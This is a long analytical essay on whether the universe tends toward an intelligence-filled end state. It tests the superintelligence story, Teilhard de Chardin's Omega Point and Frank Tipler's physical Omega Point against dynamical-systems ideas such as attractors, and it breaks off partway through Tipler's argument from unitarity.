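# Is intelligence where the cosmos is heading? The singularity, the Omega Point and the single mind

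## What it would mean for the cosmos to end in intelligence

Several writers have proposed that the universe is heading for a final state in which intelligence fills it, rules it or becomes its chief content. The proposals come from theology, cosmology and speculation about artificial intelligence (AI), and they differ on what that state is and what brings it about.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, held that evolution produces ever more conscious beings and that human thought now forms a layer around the Earth, the noosphere. He expected this layer to converge on a single centre, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

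The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega Point" for a claim about physics. He argues that the universe will collapse to a final singularity and that intelligent life will process and store an infinite amount of information during the collapse.

In the newest story, which has no single author, people build machines as capable as themselves. Those machines design better ones until they produce a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The superintelligence then spreads until all reachable matter and energy serve intelligence, a condition we can call a saturated cosmos.

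Each story is a claim about where things end, which is stronger than a claim about which way they are moving now. Dynamical systems theory has exact terms for the difference.

### Attractors and long rises

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from many different starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The starting points that lead to it make up its basin of attraction. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares the basin to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows toward the lowest point.

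The logistic equation, a standard model of population growth, shows all the parts:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate while it is small, and K is the largest size that the surroundings can support. The population stops changing at x = 0 and x = K. Slightly above zero, the bracket is close to 1, so the population grows at a rate close to r and moves away, which means that zero repels. Near K, we can write x = K + y, where y is the small gap between x and K. The equation then reduces to dy/dt ≈ −ry, so the gap shrinks whether the population is above or below K, which means that K attracts. The basin of K is every population greater than zero.

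With K = 1,000 animals and r = 0.5 per year, a population of 10 passes 500 after about nine years and 990 after about eighteen, while a population of 2,000 declines toward 1,000. If a fire kills 100 of the 1,000, numbers are back above 990 within five years. The climb from 10 is a transient, meaning behaviour that depends on the starting point and then dies away, and the final state is K. But neither r nor K is a property of x. If conditions worsen so far that r turns negative, K becomes the repeller and extinction the attractor, so every population below K dies out.

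A terminal attractor is an attractor that a system never leaves after reaching it. In *Introduction to Terminal Dynamics*, Zak uses the phrase for a state that a system reaches in finite time. That technical sense, also found in neural-network theory, does not apply here.

Mathematicians have no agreed definition of "attractor". John Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) reviewed the existing definitions and proposed a looser one, under which a closed set counts if a randomly chosen starting point has a positive chance of ending up there and no smaller closed set would attract the same points. He treated stability as a separate matter. For example, suppose each step moves a point on a circle from angle θ to θ + 1 − cos θ. Every point ends at θ = 0, but a point nudged slightly past zero travels all the way round the circle before it returns. A state can therefore attract every history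 without being stable, which is why the definition above requires both properties.

Applying the idea of an attractor to the whole universe raises a further difficulty. Attractors need dissipation, such as friction, so conservative systems do not have them, according to MathWorld's *Attractor*. In *Attractor solutions in scalar-field cosmology*, Remmen and Carroll (2013) applied this to models of cosmic expansion. Those models are Hamiltonian, so by Liouville's theorem a bundle of possible histories keeps its volume in phase space, the space of all positions and momenta. If the histories draw together in one direction, they must spread out in another. Cosmologists nevertheless speak of attractors, and when Remmen and Carroll plotted a simple energy field by its value and its rate of change, solutions from random starting points did converge. But the apparent attractor vanished when they followed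 a solution using the field's true momentum, which includes the growing volume of the universe.

They suggest that convergence on a cosmological attractor still has physical meaning if an observer can measure the quantities that converge. By the same reasoning, "the cosmos is drawn to intelligence" can at best be true of some coarse quantity, such as the amount of computation, while the differences between starting points survive elsewhere. In a swinging pendulum, for example, those differences survive in the heat that friction gives off.

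None of this machinery is visible in a graph that merely goes up. The Sun's brightness makes the point well, because its whole course is fairly well understood. Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, computed these values:

| Age of the Sun (billion years) | Stage | Brightness (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start of hydrogen burning | 0.70 |
| 4.58 | today | 1.00 |
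| 7.13 | hottest surface before the giant stage | 1.26 |
| 10.00 | end of the main, stable stage | 1.84 |
| 12.17 | peak as a red giant | 2,730 |
| 12.17 | just after that peak, burning helium | 53.7 |
| 12.30 | last pulse | 4,170 |

Afterwards the Sun becomes a white dwarf, a dense remnant with no fusion. Its surface starts above 100,000 kelvin and takes a further 10 billion years to cool to 4,000, according to *Solar structure and evolution* (2020). Its light finally falls to zero, as *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes. An observer with ten billion years of data would have seen the Sun only brighten, and the brightening would have been about to speed up enormously, even though the Sun was heading towards darkness.

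*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014) describes the same pattern in a quantity closer to the present subject, energy rate density, which is the energy that flows each second through each gram of a thing. The paper links a rise in this quantity to growing complexity. The Sun's energy rate density rises for more than 95 per cent of its lifetime of about 12 billion years, but only while fusion lasts. The growth of nervous systems, and then of computers, on one planet could be the early part of a logistic curve or of a curve like the Sun's, and we cannot tell which from the record so far.

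### Three claims and four tests

The idea that the cosmos ends in intelligence alone conflates three claims. The sufficiency claim is that growing intelligence is enough to bring about the end state, without particular goals, resources or luck. The exclusivity claim is that the end state consists of intelligence and nothing else that matters. The unity claim is that the end state is a single mind.

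Any of these can be true while the others are false. If thousands of rival machine civilisations convert every star within reach and nothing else of value remains, exclusivity holds but unity fails. The reverse is true if a single mind controls everything but keeps the Earth's forests, and the forests matter in their own right. Either outcome might have come about only because the first builders happened to design their machines to expand, in which case intelligence was not sufficient.

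Sufficiency is the easiest of the three to assume without noticing. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), describes computers expanding outward until they have used up all the accessible matter that can be converted. In the logistic equation, K is then set by the available matter, and no amount of intelligence in x explains why K is large.

Four tests apply to any proposed end state:

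1. Do many starting points lead there? If the state needs one exact sequence of accidents, its basin is small, and reaching it would be luck.
2. What drives the system? Populations need food and stars need fuel. A story that names no driver has described a trend.
3. Does the state survive disturbance? After a war, a design error or a collision, the system should come back.
4. Does it last? Supplies can run out even where no shock does any harm.

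The tests of disturbance and duration are easy to confuse, but a terminal attractor has to pass both. The Sun passes the first during its main stage, because if its core burns too fast, it heats up, expands and cools again. It fails the second because the core runs out of hydrogen after some ten billion years.

### Two conceptions of intelligence

Applying the tests requires a way to compare how much intelligence two states of the world contain. Researchers disagree about whether such a comparison is possible.

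Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter think there is. They looked through more than 70 existing definitions, by the count in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their summary, in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), reads: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give the formal version as

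Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ an environment, V the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, and w the weight that the environment carries in the sum. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could generate, provided that the total reward stays bounded. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out the attractions: one continuous scale covers everything from the simplest reactive agent up to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal, which has the highest possible score. The same paper concedes that nobody can apply the measure directly to a real agent.

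The formula leaves out the agent's own goals and the resources it uses. The environment supplies the rewards, so a high score means that the agent could reach many goals, but doesn't show which ones it would pursue if left to itself. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), consider adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". That may be right for a definition of ability, but any growth in the actual universe uses matter and energy, so the definition alone cannot support the sufficiency claim.

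The opposing view is that there are many abilities, each tied to a setting, and no scale that ranks them all. Oldenburg and colleagues call this intelligence pluralism. They call the view that a single universal capacity exists intelligence realism, and treat the two as ends of a spectrum. Their best example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping a running record of distance and direction. This method works very well on featureless ground but very badly in a forest, where an animal does better to steer by landmarks. A realist can reply that both animals are solving the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, with different equipment. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the analyst's description.

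The disagreement becomes practical when someone has to choose the weights. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.2 in the forest, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, A leads by 0.55 to 0.50. If the forest instead has a weight of 0.7 and the desert 0.3, B leads by 0.54 to 0.41, although neither agent has changed. A realist therefore has to give a reason for preferring one set of weights, and a pluralist will say that no neutral reason exists.

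Pluralism has its own problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If intelligence is whatever lets a creature cope with its surroundings, then every surviving species has it, and calling a species intelligent no longer distinguishes it from any other. A pluralist could still take the saturated cosmos seriously, since that story needs only certain skills, chiefly large-scale engineering and the capture of energy. The claim that mind as such is rising toward a summit is harder to restate in pluralist terms, because pluralists recognize no single scale on which mind could rise.

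### One mind, many minds and a singleton

A cosmos full of intelligence might be a single mind or a society of minds. In the unity claim, a mind is a single thinker that acts on one body of beliefs and aims and makes what it learns in one part available to the rest. A society consists of many such thinkers who cooperate, trade or fight. Hutter's account of the technological singularity assumes a society throughout. He imagines software agents with some autonomy that compete for computing resources much as people compete for other things, and nothing in his account of growing intelligence requires them to merge.

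The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which need not be a single mind. A world government over billions of people who disagree about nearly everything would be a singleton if it could settle any question it chose to. A single vast mind would not be a singleton if it shared its galaxy with an equal. An argument that competition ends with one winner therefore supports a singleton at most. The unity claim also needs an argument that the winner is one thinker.

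### The cosmology behind the end states

The universe is expanding. Cosmologists track this with the scale factor a, which measures how far distances between galaxies have stretched, and with the expansion rate H, the fractional growth of a per unit of time. In the units that Remmen and Carroll use, the Friedmann equation connects them:

H² = ρ/3 − κ/a²

Here ρ is the energy density, including that of matter, and κ describes the curvature of space. A closed universe has positive κ and, in the simplest case, a finite volume, just as the surface of a sphere has a finite area. An open universe has negative κ and, in the simplest case, is infinite. A flat universe has κ = 0.

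If the universe contained only matter, curvature would decide its fate. The density of matter falls as 1/a³, while the curvature term shrinks only as 1/a². In a closed universe the matter and curvature terms eventually become equal, the expansion rate H falls to zero, and collapse begins. Open and flat universes go on expanding.

Dark energy breaks this link. In 1998 astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and dark energy is the name for whatever causes this. If its density stays constant as space grows, its effect eventually exceeds those of matter and curvature, and even a closed universe can expand for ever. Measurements have not settled whether the density is constant.

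Acceleration also limits who can communicate with whom. An event horizon is a boundary beyond which no signal can ever reach a given observer. Whether one exists depends on how far light can still travel, counted on a grid that stretches along with space:

d = ∫ c dt/a(t), from now to the end of time

With constant dark energy, the scale factor a eventually grows exponentially, the integral is finite, and light leaving a galaxy beyond that distance today will never reach us. In a flat universe containing only matter, a grows as t^(2/3) and the integral grows without limit, so any two places could eventually exchange messages. A collapsing universe usually has event horizons too, because it ends before light can cross it. Tipler's theory therefore needs an unusual collapse in which the horizons disappear.

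## Teilhard's Omega Point: consciousness that converges

Teilhard worked out his Omega Point decades before Tipler borrowed the name, and his version does not depend on whether the universe expands or collapses. He set it out in a book he wrote in China in the late 1930s. His Jesuit superiors had barred him from teaching in France because of his views on evolution and original sin, and never let him publish the book. He left his manuscripts to a friend, and the book came out in 1955, the year of his death. Towers records in *Teilhard de Chardin* that when the English translation followed in 1959, several critics named it the book of the year and one thought it might be the book of the century.

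Teilhard de Chardin (1955) asks readers to treat *The Phenomenon of Man* as science rather than metaphysics or theology. He claims only to describe the order in which matter, life and thought appeared, without explaining what caused them. But he goes beyond that limit when he concludes that a being acts on evolution.

### From particles to thought

Teilhard's argument starts from the fact that people have an inner life. Scientists tend to treat this as an odd exception, which he considers bad method. Physicists learned something general from radium instead of dismissing it as an abnormal substance. In his view, an irregularity in one place is always a universal property that has become strong enough to notice. Mass, for instance, changes with velocity at every speed, but we notice the change only at very high speeds. He concludes that everything has a "within" as well as the "without" that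 physicists study. He uses "consciousness" for the whole range, from the faintest inner perception to human thought.

This step is weak. Some properties, such as mass, extend down to the smallest parts of a thing. Others belong only to arrangements of parts. A single water molecule, for example, is not even slightly liquid. Teilhard offers no way to tell which kind of property consciousness is. Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and friend of Teilhard's, is more cautious in his introduction to the English edition. He prefers to say that mind arises in complex living things that take in information and use it to guide action. *Science Survey* reports a different objection from the Rev. A. Kenny, who argued that Teilhard attacked Descartes's conclusions but kept his assumptions about the mind. Dividing every object into a measurable outside and a felt inside does look like Descartes's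 division of matter from mind, repeated in each particle.

Teilhard next proposes that the more richly organised a material structure is, the more developed its consciousness. He calls this the law of complexity and consciousness, and his evidence is the series from single cells to animals with large brains. In his view, the universe moves from a vast number of simple elements to a smaller number of complex ones. The simple elements are so numerous that we see only their averages, which obey strict laws and hide any inner spontaneity. Living things are fewer and more individual, so we can see their spontaneity.

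A correlation needs something to drive it, and Teilhard looks for the driver in energy. "To think, we must eat," he writes, yet one slice of bread can support very different thoughts, just as the same letters can make nonsense or a poem. He therefore gives up on any exchange rate between calories and ideas. Instead he supposes that all energy is psychic at bottom and that in each element it has two components:

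- Tangential energy links an element to others of the same complexity. It corresponds to energy in the ordinary scientific sense.
- Radial energy draws an element towards greater complexity and a stronger inner centre.

The two components reinforce each other. A particle with some free tangential energy can combine with its neighbours. The combination is more complex, so its radial energy is higher, and this produces a new arrangement among the elements around it. Very little physical work may be enough to produce a very good arrangement, and with it a large inner gain. Teilhard admits that in this scheme the energy of the cosmos keeps increasing, which appears to contradict the law of conservation. He suggests that the increase becomes noticeable only in living creatures, and above all in people.

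The rise is continuous, but it passes through thresholds, as water heats steadily and then boils. Life began at one threshold, with the first cells, and thought began at another, which Teilhard calls reflection. By this he means the power of a consciousness to turn in on itself and know that it knows. The bodily changes were modest. Walking on two feet freed the hands, the hands took over work from the jaws, and smaller jaw muscles gripping the skull left the brain room to grow. But he considers the inner change a difference in kind, so it must have happened in a single step between one individual and another. He is certain that no animal reflects, because an animal that did would long ago have multiplied its inventions.

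Teilhard equates reflection with intelligence in the strict sense. Below the threshold of reflection, however, his curve charts the rise of inner awareness, which Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out. An agent could score very well on their measure without any inner life, and that score alone would not move it up Teilhard's scale.

### The noosphere on a closed globe

In 1925 Teilhard coined the word "noosphere" for the thinking layer that the Earth gained with reflection. Huxley complained that Teilhard never defined it clearly. It might mean thinking people and the links between them, or the shared stock of ideas and products in which people live as fish live in water.

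Teilhard gives several reasons why this layer should draw together. Successful groups of animals normally split into separate species. Huxley counts about 8,500 species of birds and more than half a million of insects. But humans remained one species as they spread over the whole planet, because migration and intermarriage kept rejoining the branches. The shape of the Earth is another reason. A growing population could keep spreading thinly on an endless plane, but on a sphere it runs out of room, so people and ideas meet more and more often. Teilhard compares human groups to meridians, which separate at one pole and meet at the other. In a later essay, *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he adds that reflective beings are under an irresistible compulsion to communicate and finally to unite. He expects the thinking layer to end up functioning as a single vast grain of thought.

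Teilhard's argument depends heavily on the Earth's closed, round surface, which limits what it can show about the cosmos. If people or their machines settle elsewhere, they are no longer confined to that surface and the pressure of crowding eases. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star after the Sun, so minds there could not be in close touch with minds here. Teilhard's convergence happens on one planet, but in the newer story about superintelligence, intelligence spreads outwards, so crowding cannot be what unites minds.

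Crowding does not guarantee a good result on Earth either. Writing in the age of Hitler and Stalin, Teilhard describes millions of people lined up on parade grounds and standardised in factories. He calls this "the crystal instead of the cell", a union that produces mechanism when it should produce mind. He regards totalitarianism as a distortion of something magnificent, but he concedes that the process has gone into reverse.

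More knowledge would not correct it either. Teilhard expected science to gain control of heredity and perhaps to create new forms of life. He even anticipated the step on which Ray Kurzweil and others later based their accounts of the future, writing that "thought might artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself". But he immediately added that science, however far it goes, will still face the problem of grouping individuals in a whole that gives each its final value.

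### Why Omega must already exist

Teilhard's answer is love, by which he means the affinity of one being for another. He thinks this affinity exists in rudimentary form even in molecules. He argues that only love joins people by what is deepest in them, since shared economic interests, and scientific work while it remains abstract, connect them only on the surface. He answers the objection that nobody can love more than a few people by saying that our response to nature, beauty or music already reaches towards the whole of things. But he thinks people cannot give themselves to an anonymous number, so humanity needs someone at its centre if it is to unite through love.

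Teilhard gives two reasons why this centre must exist now. First, love weakens with distance, above all distance in time, so a centre that formed only at the end of history could not attract anyone today. Second, everything people build on Earth will vanish with it, and he thinks reflective beings cannot keep striving for something bound to disappear. Omega must therefore survive the collapse of the physical forces behind evolution. The four attributes he gives it are autonomy, actuality, irreversibility and transcendence. It appears at the end of the series but also stands outside it, having "already emerged", and he calls it the Prime Mover ahead.

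*Body of Christ in Teilhard*, a 1964 article in *Theological Studies*, explains that people must believe in a present and personal Omega before they can freely unite. Teilhard wrote in 1946 that the cosmic attributes of Christ take on their full dimension only in a spiritual and convergent evolution, and *The Cosmo-Mystic* accordingly treats Omega and Christ as one.

Teilhard's two reasons describe what humanity would need in order to converge, but they are not evidence that Omega exists, because a need can go unmet. The British immunologist Peter Medawar, in his 1961 review of *The Phenomenon of Man*, singles out Teilhard's claim that the best guarantee that a thing will happen is that it appears to us vitally necessary. Even if Teilhard is right that people cannot unite without such a centre, they may never unite. Someone who already believes in Christ on other grounds can accept the argument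 as an account of how that belief fits with evolution, but then those other grounds, not the fossils, support the belief.

Omega also differs from a mathematical attractor because, in Teilhard's account, it already exerts a pull. A population approaches its carrying capacity, K, because of the births and deaths at each moment, not because anything at K pulls on it.

On the test of disturbance, Teilhard grants that a comet, an epidemic or a war could end humanity, but he infers from past evolution that we have nothing to fear. The inference is weak because only a planet where life has survived can have anyone to study its past. On the test of duration, he expects the Earth to die and the noosphere to separate from it. He believes that an animal's radial energy sinks back into tangential energy at death, while a person's escapes to Omega. The end state lasts because it is no longer subject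 to physics, so no measurement of matter or energy could count against it.

### Persons who unite without merging

Teilhard expects each consciousness to remain conscious of itself at the end and to grow more distinct as it approaches Omega, the centre. His principle is that "union differentiates", meaning that the parts of any organised whole, whether a body, a society or a community of minds, become more fully themselves. He rejects the kinds of pantheism in which individuals disappear like grains of salt in water. He says the egoist has confused individuality, which means being separate, with personality, which grows through other people. In his view, lovers possess themselves most completely when they say they are lost in each other.

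The biological analogy has limits. A nerve cell and a liver cell differ because each has specialised, and neither can live for long outside a body. Specialisation in a factory makes workers different from one another without making any of them more of a person. Teilhard sees this and adds the condition that people must meet "centre to centre". With that condition, "union differentiates" describes only the unions he thinks worth having, rather than organised wholes in general.

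The proviso bears directly on the unity claim, that the end state is a single mind. Some passages seem to describe one thinker, since each element in the completed noosphere sees, feels, desires and suffers the same things as all the others at the same time. Huxley found the text unclear here and thought that Teilhard sometimes wanted individual variety to merge. But Teilhard says that each element does this "for itself", and he describes the final state as a distinct centre at the core of a system of centres. The elements would therefore remain many, just as a thousand people who shared every thought would still be a thousand people. Sutton (2010), in *Teilhard de Chardin's Christocentric Trinitarianism*, identifies Teilhard's model as the Trinity, the Christian doctrine that three persons are one God. Omega satisfies the unity claim only in a special sense, with one centre and a shared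 awareness but many subjects.

For Teilhard, growing intelligence is not sufficient. The process needs love, which people can refuse, and a centre that intelligence did not create. In Sutton's reading, the driving force is even further removed from intelligence. She writes that Teilhard understood the Holy Spirit, rather than random variation and natural selection, as the power that awakens spirit in matter.

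Exclusivity is a closer case, because matter falls away and the universe finally conserves persons. But the love between them is part of what makes the end worth reaching. Brilliant minds with no interest in one another would not form Omega, however much they knew.

### Medawar and the meaning of radial energy

Medawar thought that most of the book was nonsense, hidden by its style. His most serious charge is that Teilhard "cheats with words". Energy, force, tension and dimension have exact meanings in physics, but Teilhard uses them as metaphors while writing as if they were still scientific terms. A calorimeter can measure how many joules a slice of bread releases when it burns, whereas radial energy has no unit and no instrument to measure it. Teilhard himself denies that there is a fixed rate of conversion between it and physical energy. He also says that complexity increases in geometrical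 progression from simple animals to higher ones, but he has no numerical measure of complexity to support this.

Medawar suggests that radial energy could mean information content, as communication engineers use the term. On this reading, a fertilised human egg is "higher" than a bacterium because it carries richer genetic instructions. But he calls it a silly conceit to identify this quantity with consciousness.

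The translation gives Teilhard something measurable, but it measures the wrong quantity. As engineers measure information, a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses carries 1,000 bits, while a string that alternates heads and tails carries almost none. Pure noise scores highest, and nobody thinks noise is the most conscious thing there is. A defender today might turn to integrated information theory, a contested proposal in neuroscience. It assigns a number to how far a system's parts form a single whole, and its supporters take that number as the amount of consciousness. That would come closer to what Teilhard meant, but it would still only measure a system's state, and Teilhard needs a force that pushes systems towards that state. This part of Medawar's objection seems to have no good answer.

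The best defence of Teilhard gives up the force and keeps the rest of his account. Huxley wrote his introduction in 1958, before Medawar's criticism, and had already set out what a naturalist could accept. He treats the two energies as bold speculation and remarks that the subject needs new terms. In his retelling, which doesn't rely on these energies, evolution has produced higher degrees of organisation and awareness, it continues in human beings mainly through culture, and communication is joining people into one "interthinking" group.

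Huxley also describes evolution as running against the second law of thermodynamics, by which energy degrades and differences even out. Medawar calls this a confusion, and he is right about Teilhard, who claims that something in the cosmos escapes entropy altogether. Huxley's version is easier to correct, because he says evolution increases order with the aid of the Sun's energy. The second law forbids a fall in entropy only in an isolated system. The Earth receives sunlight and radiates heat, so order can increase here while disorder increases by more elsewhere.

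Medawar also answered this kind of defence. He pointed out that Huxley mostly drew parallels with his own ideas, and that the one thing Huxley could not follow, the attempt to reconcile Christianity with evolution, is what the book is about. Later admirers also defend only part of the argument. The biologist David Sloan Wilson wrote in 2019 that *The Phenomenon of Man* was scientifically prophetic in many ways and described his own book as an updated version of it. Others have seen a forecast of the internet in the noosphere. These readers defend the middle of the argument, where culture evolves and a planet becomes connected, but this does not amount to defending the claims that atoms have an inner life or that a centre draws evolution from ahead. Biologists still dispute Medawar's further point that evolution has no main axis.

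Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023) reproduces a milder complaint from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He admired many passages but distrusted a text that people with opposite views could read with equal enthusiasm. Huxley, an evolutionary humanist who rejected the supernatural, and the theologians who find Christ in Omega are a fair example of such readers.

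### The warning of 1962 and after

The Catholic authorities had their own objections. In 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican body then responsible for doctrine, issued a *monitum*, or formal warning, about Teilhard's works. It expressly declined to judge the science, but said the works were full of ambiguities and even serious errors that offended Catholic doctrine. It urged bishops, heads of religious orders, seminaries and universities to protect people's minds, especially those of the young, from the works. The Holy Office never placed any of his books on the Index of Forbidden Books, so Catholics were warned about them but not banned from reading them. It did not list the errors, but original sin had been the point of conflict since the 1920s. Huxley also expected theologians to find the book's treatment of sin and suffering inadequate.

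The Vatican's tone later changed. In 2009 Pope Benedict XVI, preaching in Aosta Cathedral on Paul's Letter to the Romans, spoke of Teilhard's "great vision" of a cosmic liturgy in which the universe becomes a living host, the consecrated bread of the Mass. Observers have since speculated that the Vatican might withdraw the warning. But Benedict was speaking about worship and the final destiny of creation, and he did not endorse Teilhard's account of how evolution works. A Catholic can accept that destiny on Paul's authority without believing in radial energy or any law that consciousness must rise.

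## Tipler's Omega Point: infinite computation in a collapsing universe

Tipler kept Teilhard's name for the end of history, the Omega Point, but reached it by different reasoning. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, Tipler (1989) uses cosmology and computer science to build a theory that he thinks experiments could refute.

Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, defines a living being as anything that codes information preserved by natural selection. He accepts that this makes cars alive, since factories copy them and buyers select among them. He defines a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, meaning that it converses so well that a judge takes it for a human. He grants that people who love, worship or listen to music experience more than calculation. But he argues that at the level of physics all these activities are information processing, so life cannot exist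 where physics rules out processing.

Tipler's story therefore describes growth in the amount of computation, not necessarily in intelligence, which Legg and Hutter define as the ability to achieve goals. For example, a machine that printed the digits of π for ever would process unlimited information but achieve very little.

### What it means for life to continue for ever

Tipler says that life continues for ever if three conditions hold:

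1. Information processing continues along at least one world line, the path of an object through space and time, all the way to the end of time.
2. The total information processed between now and the end is infinite, counting only the region that can communicate with that world line.
3. The amount of information stored in that region can grow without limit as the end approaches.

In the second condition, Tipler measures life by thoughts instead of years. By this measure, someone who has thought ten times as much as the average person has lived ten times as long. A universe that lasts a finite number of years could then contain an endless life if thinking speeds up enough.

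The third condition prevents repetition. A memory of ten bits has 1,024 possible states, so an isolated machine with that memory must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat the same loop. A larger memory only makes the loop longer. Tipler compares this to Nietzsche's eternal return, in which everything recurs infinitely often, and thinks such a life would be meaningless.

### Light that keeps circling

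Tipler rejects universes that expand forever, although the physicist Freeman Dyson had argued that life could last in one. Tipler says that in a flat universe, sending signals across the living region would eventually take more energy than is available. In an open one, he says, matter spreads out too fast to form ever larger memories. He is therefore left with a closed universe that collapses.

A collapse at the same rate in every direction would still be fatal to life. Light can circle a closed universe, but Tipler calculates that a ray can complete at most one circuit between the Big Bang and the end if matter dominates, and half a circuit if radiation does. Event horizons then form and separate life into groups that can no longer reach one another.

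An uneven collapse can remove the horizon in one direction. In a pattern named after the mathematician Abraham Taub, the universe shrinks in one direction while its size in the other two stays the same. If t is the time left, the length in the shrinking direction is proportional to t. The distance that light covers in that direction, measured on a grid that shrinks with space, is then ∫ dt/t. This grows without limit as t approaches zero, so light can circle the universe in that direction any number of times. In the other two directions the integral is ∫ dt, which is finite, so the horizons remain.

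The American physicist Charles Misner suggested that a universe could be squashed in each direction in turn. He was thinking of the Big Bang, and dropped the idea when he saw how improbable it was that a universe would pass from one extreme squashing to the next. Tipler argues that life would make it happen. Einstein's equations are chaotic during this kind of collapse, so small pushes have large effects, and beings who had spread through the whole universe could choose the pushes. If they controlled only part of the universe, horizons would form around them.

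When no horizons remain, every world line can exchange signals with every other until the end. In Roger Penrose's scheme for labelling the edge of spacetime, all these world lines end at the same point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point. He gives it the attributes of God because he expects that by then life will be everywhere, control all matter and energy, and have stored all the information that exists. He also expects it to resurrect the dead by running perfect simulations of them.

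Without life, however, the universe would almost certainly drift away from the Omega Point, because Taub's pattern is unstable. In Tipler's scenario, life would have to correct the collapse infinitely often, much as a person balancing a broom upright on their palm must keep adjusting it.

### Infinite thought in finite time

Energy is the other requirement. Storing a bit irreversibly takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The 1989 article mistakenly has this minimum falling as the temperature rises, which the 1994 book corrects. A collapsing universe heats up, so each bit takes more energy to store than the last, and the energy supply has to grow faster than the energy needed per bit.

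Tipler proposes drawing this energy from shear, the difference between the rates at which the universe contracts in different directions. Radiation becomes hotter along the short direction than along the long ones, and a temperature difference can drive an engine. The energy ultimately comes from gravity. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, explains that gravitational energy is negative and, in a closed universe, exactly cancels all the positive energy. As the universe shrinks, gravitational energy becomes more negative without limit, so the positive energy can grow without limit too.

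The growth rates follow from Taub's pattern, again with t as the time left:

- Volume shrinks in proportion to t, so average size is R ∝ t^(1/3).
- The density of shear energy grows as 1/t². Multiplying by the volume gives a total of E ∝ 1/t.
- Temperature rises as size falls, so T ∝ 1/R = t^(−1/3).

Energy therefore becomes available at a rate of 1/t². Dividing by the cost per bit gives a processing rate of t^(−5/3), and adding this up until only t remains gives a total that grows as t^(−2/3). In relative units:

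| Time left | Average size | Temperature | Shear energy | Bits processed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1/10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1/100 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Each time the remaining time falls to a thousandth of its previous value, the total rises a hundredfold, without limit. The appendix to Tipler's book gives the same growth in shear energy and reaches the same conclusion. It also covers storage. The Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region can hold, is proportional to the region's energy times its radius. Here that product also grows as t^(−2/3), so memory can expand without limit.

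The mathematics is sound, but it relies on physics nobody has tested. General relativity probably fails at the Planck scale, where quantum effects on gravity become strong. If we count only from one second before the end to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds before it, the number of bits grows by a finite factor of about 7 × 10^28.

The circuits of light run out even sooner. By Tipler's figures, one circuit requires the universe to shrink by a factor of about 70, so a round of all three directions requires a factor of about 340,000. In his model, the universe first expands to roughly 340,000 times its present size, which would cool the background radiation to about a hundred-thousandth of a kelvin. Light could then complete only six full rounds before the collapse heated the radiation to the Planck temperature, about 10^32 kelvin. Tipler has argued that ordinary methods of quantising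 gravity remain valid right up to the singularity. All but a finite part of the infinite life he predicts depends on this claim, and few physicists share his confidence in it.

### From a possibility to a law

So far the theory implies only that life could survive in a suitable universe. Barrow and Tipler had already proposed something stronger in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). Their Final Anthropic Principle states that intelligent information processing must come into existence in the universe and will then never die out. They offered no proof. The critic Martin Gardner suggested renaming it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle. In 1989 Tipler still assumed that the universe can sustain life indefinitely and worked out what would follow. By 2007 he was claiming that the known laws of physics require life to survive.

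Tipler's later argument begins with unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the complete state of a system at one time fixes its state at all other times, earlier and later. Physicists have excellent reasons to keep this rule. But Tipler also calls it a form of teleology, because a full description of the future would determine the past. The rule works the same way in both directions, so it doesn't make the future a goal. A detailed enough description of where the balls end up on a billiard table would determine the opening shot, but that doesn't mean the players were aiming for those positions.

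The next premise concerns black holes. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that they radiate and slowly shrink, and he argued that complete evaporation would destroy the information inside them. That would violate unitarity. Every black hole has time to evaporate if the universe expands for ever, so Tipler concludes that the expansion must end. At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astrophysicist Martin Rees objected that many physicists, including himself, did not accept Hawking's proof. Tipler replied that most of them still had to explain how the information gets out, and that every explanation except his own required new laws of physics.

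That reply depends heavily on one disputed calculation. Hawking himself abandoned the claim in 2004. Since 2019, theorists working with simplified models have derived the pattern of radiation expected if the information escapes. They still disagree about how it escapes, but endless expansion no longer looks like a clear breach of unitarity.

Tipler then uses the Bekenstein bound and the second law of thermodynamics to rule out horizons. If horizons form during the collapse, the region that any observer can reach shrinks to nothing. The bound then forces the information in that region, and so its entropy, to zero. This would violate the second law, under which entropy never decreases, so Tipler concludes that horizons cannot exist. By a theorem of H. J. Seifert, a universe without horizons must be closed.

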